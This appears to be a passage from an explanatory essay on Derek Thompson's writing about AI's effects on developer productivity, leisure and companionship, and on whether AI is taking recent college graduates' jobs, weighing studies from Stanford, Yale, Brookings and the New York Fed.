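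There was little sign of Thompson's procrastination. Developers were active on about one more day a month than before, and activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent of the total. He and colleagues calculated that the extra days explained at most a fifth of the gain, so most of it came from getting more done in a day. These developers look more like the housewives than like a columnist avoiding a deadline. (The records only cover work on code, however, and wouldn't show what anyone did while the AI was running.)

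A pull request is not yet a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. Developers who adopted every available kind of AI tool made 180 percent more commits, which are saved sets of changes. They worked on 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases, the packaged versions meant for users.

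Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and launching products. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can stand in for the other, at 0.25. A value below one means that each is of limited use without more of the other. If code *C* and human effort *H* count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

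output = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

With one unit each of code and human effort, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by about 21 percent, but even unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent, because human effort stays the same. The equal weights are only illustrative, and AI may take over more of the later stages, which would raise the limit.

Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four online marketplaces they examined, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The researchers also cite evidence that new book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality declined. These findings are close to Thompson's prediction about academics, though he discussed how much people would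 write, not whether anyone would read it.

### Longer days and the national figures

More recent surveys suggest that AI can lengthen the working day. Wilkins (2026), in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, reports that heavy users spend up to 90 minutes more at work each day. David Brooks wrote in The Atlantic, in a passage quoted in *Need for cognition*, that many people use the time they save to take on new tasks, and he cited a finding by ActivTrak that focused, uninterrupted work had fallen by 9 percent. ActivTrak sells software for monitoring employees, so it has an interest in employers worrying about this. Ambitious people may also both work late and use AI heavily, in which case AI isn't the cause of their longer hours. The extra day a month at the software company is better evidence because it comes from following the same people over time, and it is a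 much smaller effect.

All of this is hard to see in national productivity statistics, which divide everything that businesses produce by all the hours people work in them. The figures also move when companies buy other equipment, demand changes, or employment shifts between industries, and nobody can observe the same economy without AI to isolate its effect. Suppose half of American workers used chatbots and saved 2.8 percent of their hours, as users in Denmark did, and put all the saved time into equally valuable work. Output per hour would rise by 1.4 percent. Spread over the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, that is about 0.4 percentage points a year, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. Steam and electricity took decades to show clearly in such figures.

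The calculation also leaves out most playful use of AI. OpenAI reported in 2025 that nearly 70 percent of ChatGPT use was unrelated to work, according to Salvaggio. Someone who asks for a sea shanty at home loses no working time, and the official figures don't count their enjoyment as output.

### Time with machines

By 2025, Thompson was more worried about what people did with their free time. In *The Anti-Social Century*, Thompson (2025) wrote that the typical American adult gained six hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 1995 and spent almost all of it watching television. He thought Americans had used this time badly. In-person socializing fell by more than 20 percent between 2003 and 2023.

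He feared that AI companions would make this worse. Character.ai, the most popular companion platform, had tens of millions of monthly users, who spent an average of 93 minutes a day chatting on it. The psychologist Nick Epley told him that a companion could be set up never to criticize its user or have a bad day, but that people need to learn to deal with others who disagree and disappoint. Epley also expected spoken conversation to make the machines feel much more real. Thompson agreed, but suspected that people born in the 2010s or 2020s might not. They might decide that they want sympathy, humor and validation from a friend, which a machine can supply more reliably. He thought technologists might build a machine that does "the work of so many friends" long before one that does the work of many Einsteins.

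The 93 minutes don't show that AI is replacing friends, because users might otherwise have spent them watching television. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI came closer to testing this in a four-week trial with 981 people, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025). People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and to socialize less. That fits Thompson's fear but doesn't establish it, because the researchers randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and conversation. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use.

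After leaving the magazine, Thompson also worried that people were reading, writing and thinking less. In "The End of Thinking", quoted in duncan.dev's *The end of thinking*, he described this as "lobotomizing ourselves" in preparation for the supposed arrival of a super-brain.

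## Did he think AI was taking graduates' jobs?

Thompson thought it was possible when he first raised the question, at the end of April 2025, in his *Atlantic* article "Something Alarming Is Happening to the Job Market." He has changed his mind several times since. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had reported that conditions for recent college graduates had "deteriorated noticeably" within a few months and that 5.8 percent of them were unemployed. Even new MBAs from elite business schools were struggling to find work. Law school applications were surging, which reminded Thompson of how young people had waited out the financial crisis in graduate school.

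He saw three plausible explanations and thought that each might be a little bit true.

### A bad decade, a cheaper degree or a machine

The job market for young people might never have recovered from the pandemic, or even from the Great Recession. The Harvard economist David Deming told Thompson that young people had been finding it harder to get work for at least ten years. Many employers stopped hiring in the recession, and the pandemic cut short the slow recovery. When inflation rose, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates, which hurt technology companies more than most. On the job site Indeed, the share of postings that were for programmers fell by more than half after 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year, so the fall could look like the effect of AI even if interest rates caused all of it.

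A college degree might also be worth less than it used to be. Researchers at the San Francisco Fed found that the gap in lifetime earnings between college and high-school graduates stopped widening around 2010. Employers also asked for a degree in a smaller share of online job postings. Thompson added that college still pays off on average, and that it is good news if workers without degrees are catching up. Deming gave another reason a week later, on Thompson's podcast *The Job Market for Young Grads Is Flashing Red* (2025). About 40 percent of Americans in their late twenties now had a bachelor's degree, up from 30 percent just before the Great Recession, and most of the growth came from less selective universities.

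Another possibility was that AI might have started to replace young graduates. Deming pointed out that generative AI can do much of what white-collar companies hire them for, such as reading, pulling information together, and producing reports and presentations. Much like the Oxford ranking of 2013, that argument is about what companies could do. Thompson turned to a graph for signs that they were actually doing it.

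### The recent-grad gap

The graph showed an indicator that he called the recent-grad gap, which is the unemployment rate of the whole labour force minus that of recent college graduates. The New York Fed counts people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree as recent graduates. The gap is usually positive, because new graduates are fairly cheap to employ and have just spent four years studying. In the spring of 2025 the overall rate was about 4.2 percent, so the calculation was

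4.2 − 5.8 = −1.6 percentage points.

Thompson wrote that this was the lowest figure for any month in at least four decades. (The New York Fed publishes its own series only from 1990, which is 35 years.)

What he called the strong interpretation was that companies were replacing young workers with machines, which would be expected to produce this result. He imagined law firms giving paralegal work to AI, and consultancies realising that five 22-year-olds with ChatGPT could do the work of 20. He also described two less direct ways AI could hurt graduates. A recession could push companies to cut staff and get more out of their software, and companies that spent heavily on AI infrastructure might have less money for new hires.

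Thompson then explained why he doubted the strong interpretation. If AI were doing that much work, productivity should have surged, but a surge was hard to find in the data. In a survey released in 2024, the New York Fed had found that AI had a negligible effect on companies' hiring. Karin Kimbrough, LinkedIn's chief economist, told him she saw no clear evidence yet of AI displacing workers. She thought some businesses were too focused on the next quarter's profits to hire people who take time to train.

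The productivity objection is weaker than it sounds. New graduates are a small part of the workforce, so companies could replace many of them without noticeably changing national output per hour. The survey is better evidence, though managers may not count a job they never advertised as lost to AI.

### A yellow light turns red

Thompson concluded that the job market for young graduates was "flashing a yellow light" and that the gap was a number to watch. His first sentence called the situation "potentially alarming", but the headline dropped "potentially". The line beneath it announced a new sign that AI was competing with college graduates, which presented one of his three explanations as the main finding. Magazine editors usually write the headlines, but within a week his own podcast had also changed the yellow light to red. In that episode, Deming thought economic uncertainty was the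 most likely explanation.

Other outlets dropped more of the caution. *Shaky starts*, a digest of press coverage in The Week, summarized his column as stating that machines were already replacing people in paralegal work, consulting and programming. Thompson had offered those as examples of what the strong interpretation would look like, and the digest left out his reasons for doubting it. In August, in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, Thompson called his original claim "hedged" and listed the stronger versions that had followed. Axios had reported that AI was keeping recent graduates out of work, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had predicted that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years.

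### What else moves the gap

Recent graduates' advantage in unemployment had been shrinking long before ChatGPT. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, points out that they usually had lower unemployment than the labour force as a whole in the 1990s and early 2000s, but that the two rates were about the same by the eve of the pandemic. In March 2019, unemployment was 3.6 percent among recent graduates and 3.8 percent overall. So AI can't explain why graduates lost most of their advantage, though it might help explain how the remaining 0.2 points became a disadvantage of 1.6 points.

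Some of the narrowing also occurs because the gap is measured in percentage points, so it shrinks as overall unemployment falls. Suppose graduates are always 30 percent less likely to be unemployed than workers overall. When the overall rate is 10 percent, theirs is 7 percent, and the gap is 3 points. When the overall rate falls to 4 percent, theirs is 2.8 percent, and the gap is 1.2 points. A small gap is therefore less alarming when unemployment is low, but this effect could never make the gap negative.

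The gap can also fall because other workers do better. If graduates' unemployment stays at 5 percent while the overall rate drops from 5 to 4 percent, the gap falls by a point even though graduates are no worse off. Deming told Thompson that people without degrees were doing very well, and he was talking mainly about their wages.

Unemployment rates can improve even when workers do worse. The government counts people as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks. If 90 of 100 young people without degrees have jobs and the other 10 are looking, their unemployment rate is 10 percent. If four of those 10 stop looking, six out of 96 are unemployed, and the rate drops to about 6 percent although nobody has found a job. Something like this has happened. Waldron calculates in *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* that the share of young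 non-graduates who were working or looking for work fell by 2.6 percentage points between 2006 and 2025, while the share of young graduates fell by 0.8 points.

A year after Thompson's column, Rogé Karma, who writes about economics for The Atlantic, called the case for blaming AI a "statistical mirage" in *The job market for young people is brutal. Is AI to blame?* (Karma, 2026). He cited the economists Adam Ozimek and Nathan Goldschlag, who measured employment among everyone aged 25 and under except full-time students. On that measure, young people without degrees had fared worse than graduates since 2023.

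"Mirage" is too strong a word for Thompson's own indicator. He compared graduates with the whole labour force, and young people without degrees are too small a part of it to change the overall unemployment rate much when they give up looking for work. Unemployment of nearly 6 percent is also still high for graduates by past standards. Ozimek and Goldschlag's finding matters more to the question of whether AI is to blame. Chatbots can do less of the work that young people without degrees usually do, so if that group has done even worse than graduates, something other than AI is probably hurting both.

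### The Stanford payroll study

The recent-grad gap does not show which jobs graduates were failing to get. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined this using monthly records from ADP, a company that runs the payroll for millions of American workers. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do. They found that since generative AI had come into wide use, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed.

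That figure comes from comparing jobs within the same company. If a company stops hiring because interest rates have risen, its exposed and less exposed jobs should suffer about equally. The economists also used data on conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to separate occupations in which people mostly hand whole tasks to AI from those in which they use it to learn or get feedback. Young people's employment fell in the first group, which included accounting and much software work, but not in the second. Employment among older workers in exposed jobs held steady or rose.

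Thompson asked why other researchers had found nothing. Chandar answered that he had been one of them. He had used the government's monthly household survey, which contains too few software engineers in their early twenties to conclude much about them.

Brynjolfsson told Thompson that the study was not a causal test, and he and his co-authors have since become more careful about timing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reported in February that, with the fullest set of controls, the decline was statistically significant only from 2024. Other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. The later date makes the AI explanation more believable in one way, since few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months of its release. But readers of graphs that start in November 2022 will probably attribute too much of the decline to AI.

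*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extended the records to June 2026. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of young workers had fallen by about 11 percent in highly exposed occupations and grown by about 10 percent in less exposed ones. The exposed group was about 19 percent smaller than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall by the same measure had been 15 percent. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people and had not let many more go.

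The three economists also listed reasons for caution. The difference shrinks when they account for education, some of it was visible before people used AI widely, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The comparisons within companies had also become more sensitive to the choice of statistical method. The payroll figures are also hard to apply to Thompson's question about graduates because they cover young workers in general, including customer-service agents, many of whom never went to college.

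### A fire in the kitchen

Researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution took a much broader view and found no sign of disruption. The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (October 2025) tracked how the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. The mix was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, but the faster change had begun before AI spread. Workers' exposure to AI had no visible relation to changes in employment or unemployment.

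This is easier to reconcile with the Stanford result than their headlines suggest. If young workers in exposed jobs make up, say, 2 percent of the workforce and their numbers fall by 13 percent, total employment falls by about a quarter of 1 percent, even if none of them finds other work. Molly Kinder of Brookings, one of the researchers, told Roytburg (2025), in *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real*, that their method could detect a house on fire but would miss a stove fire in the kitchen. In Dallas Fed research titled *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) also found that employment in exposed occupations had fallen only for younger workers, with at most a slight effect on national unemployment.

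Karma cited results that are harder to reconcile with the Stanford study. The economist Ernie Tedeschi found that unemployment among young workers had risen most since mid-2023 in the occupations least exposed to AI, such as construction workers and fitness trainers. Karma also noted that more software developers had jobs than ever before. This is weaker evidence against the study, because total employment can rise while companies hire fewer beginners, which is the pattern the Stanford economists described.

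### Uncertainty and remote work

The Berkeley economist Brad DeLong blamed policy instead. In July 2025, he argued that companies couldn't plan because they didn't know what would happen to tariffs, immigration, inflation and regulation (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Top economist Brad DeLong to recent college grads*). They kept their existing staff and postponed hiring, which hurts people who don't have a job yet. DeLong added that technology companies were putting AI chips ahead of junior hires, because they thought they needed the chips to compete and could put off the cost of new staff. If so, AI would be taking graduates' jobs by using money that could have paid them, without doing any of their work, as Thompson had suggested in April.

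Karma gave a similar account. He called the result the "big freeze," in which layoffs were rare but hiring had slowed to levels last seen shortly after the Great Recession. Thompson compared it to a full hotel, which is comfortable for the guests but useless to anyone still looking for a room.

Uncertainty explains well why young people in general are struggling. It explains less clearly why young accountants would be hurt more than young health aides, or why that difference would appear within a single company. Deming's view of graduates as an investment may explain the difference. A health aide is useful almost at once, while a junior analyst may take years to repay the cost of training, so a company facing uncertainty would cut the analyst first. But this doesn't easily explain why the losses were in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI.

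Economists at the New York Fed attributed 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners, according to The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment*. That rise was small, from an average of 3.1 percent in 2017–2019 to 3.7 percent in 2022–2025 for graduates under 29, so remote work would account for about 0.4 percentage points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their result held when they allowed for remote work.

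### The class of 2026

The recent-grad gap has not kept falling as AI has improved. In the first quarter of 2026, unemployment was 5.6 percent for recent graduates and 4.2 percent overall, according to Entrepreneur's *How Today’s Tough Job Market Could Haunt Recent Graduates for Years*, a gap of −1.4 points and slightly better than when Thompson wrote. By the third quarter, recent graduates' unemployment had dropped to 5.2 percent, the lowest in more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026).

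Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked separately at the summer of 2026 because they thought this might be the first graduating class to encounter widespread AI at work. Recent graduates' unemployment is always nearly two percentage points higher in summer, so they used the government's household survey to compare June, July and August with the same months in earlier years. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

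Fairlie and Wu could be right about unemployment and the Stanford economists right about jobs exposed to AI, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a shop isn't unemployed. The New York Fed estimated that 42.5 percent of recent graduates were in jobs that don't usually require a degree in the third quarter, the same share as at the end of 2025, when it was the highest since 2020. On this evidence, companies have probably cut back on hiring beginners for some work that AI can do, but not enough to raise graduates' unemployment noticeably.

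### Yes, no, yes, no

By the summer of 2025, Thompson had decided that AI was probably not hurting young people's employment. He then called the Stanford study the most compelling evidence so far that it was, and wrote that he was moving back towards his "initial gut instinct". In April 2026 he interviewed Karma for his podcast, in an episode called *The Job Market for Young People Is Brutal*. Summing up his year, he called the question "clear as mud" and said that he had first thought the answer was yes, and that economists and others had then persuaded him of no, yes and no again.

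The opening "yes" is a simplification. In August 2025 he had described the same column as a "possibly", which is closer to what he wrote. He deserves credit for changing his mind when someone produced new evidence. But he kept treating the question as yes-or-no, when the evidence was mostly about how much AI was affecting employment and for whom.

The graduates' figures can't settle the larger question of whether AI will destroy jobs on a mass scale. In *The Doomsday Scenario for AI and Jobs*, Thompson (2026) discussed that question in February with Josh Tyrangiel, who had just written an Atlantic cover story on the subject. Tyrangiel offered two reasons to expect rapid losses. People had to wire every factory for electricity, but AI can help install itself. Investors also want results from the billions companies have spent on AI, which pushes executives to cut jobs even before the software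 is good enough. If Tyrangiel is right about investors, layoffs would be poor evidence that AI can do the work.

Thompson's strongest argument on the other side was that new technologies have historically spread slowly. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, but it took until the 1940s for half of American households to have one. Thompson acknowledged that AI was spreading faster. By the survey figures he cited, at least half of Americans were already using it every week, while almost nobody had a light bulb three years after Edison's patent.

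By May he was more confident. In *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse*, Thompson (2026) told the economist Alex Imas that they both found an AI job apocalypse implausible, then asked him for the best case that it would happen. Imas described an argument by Philip Trammell, in which AI invents so many cheap and appealing new products that people spend almost all their money on them and almost none on anything made by human labour. Imas countered with the example of Starbucks, which automated much of its service for speed, then brought back baristas and handwritten names on cups because it had lost the personal touch. This example is more encouraging for baristas than for graduates hired to write reports for clients they never meet.
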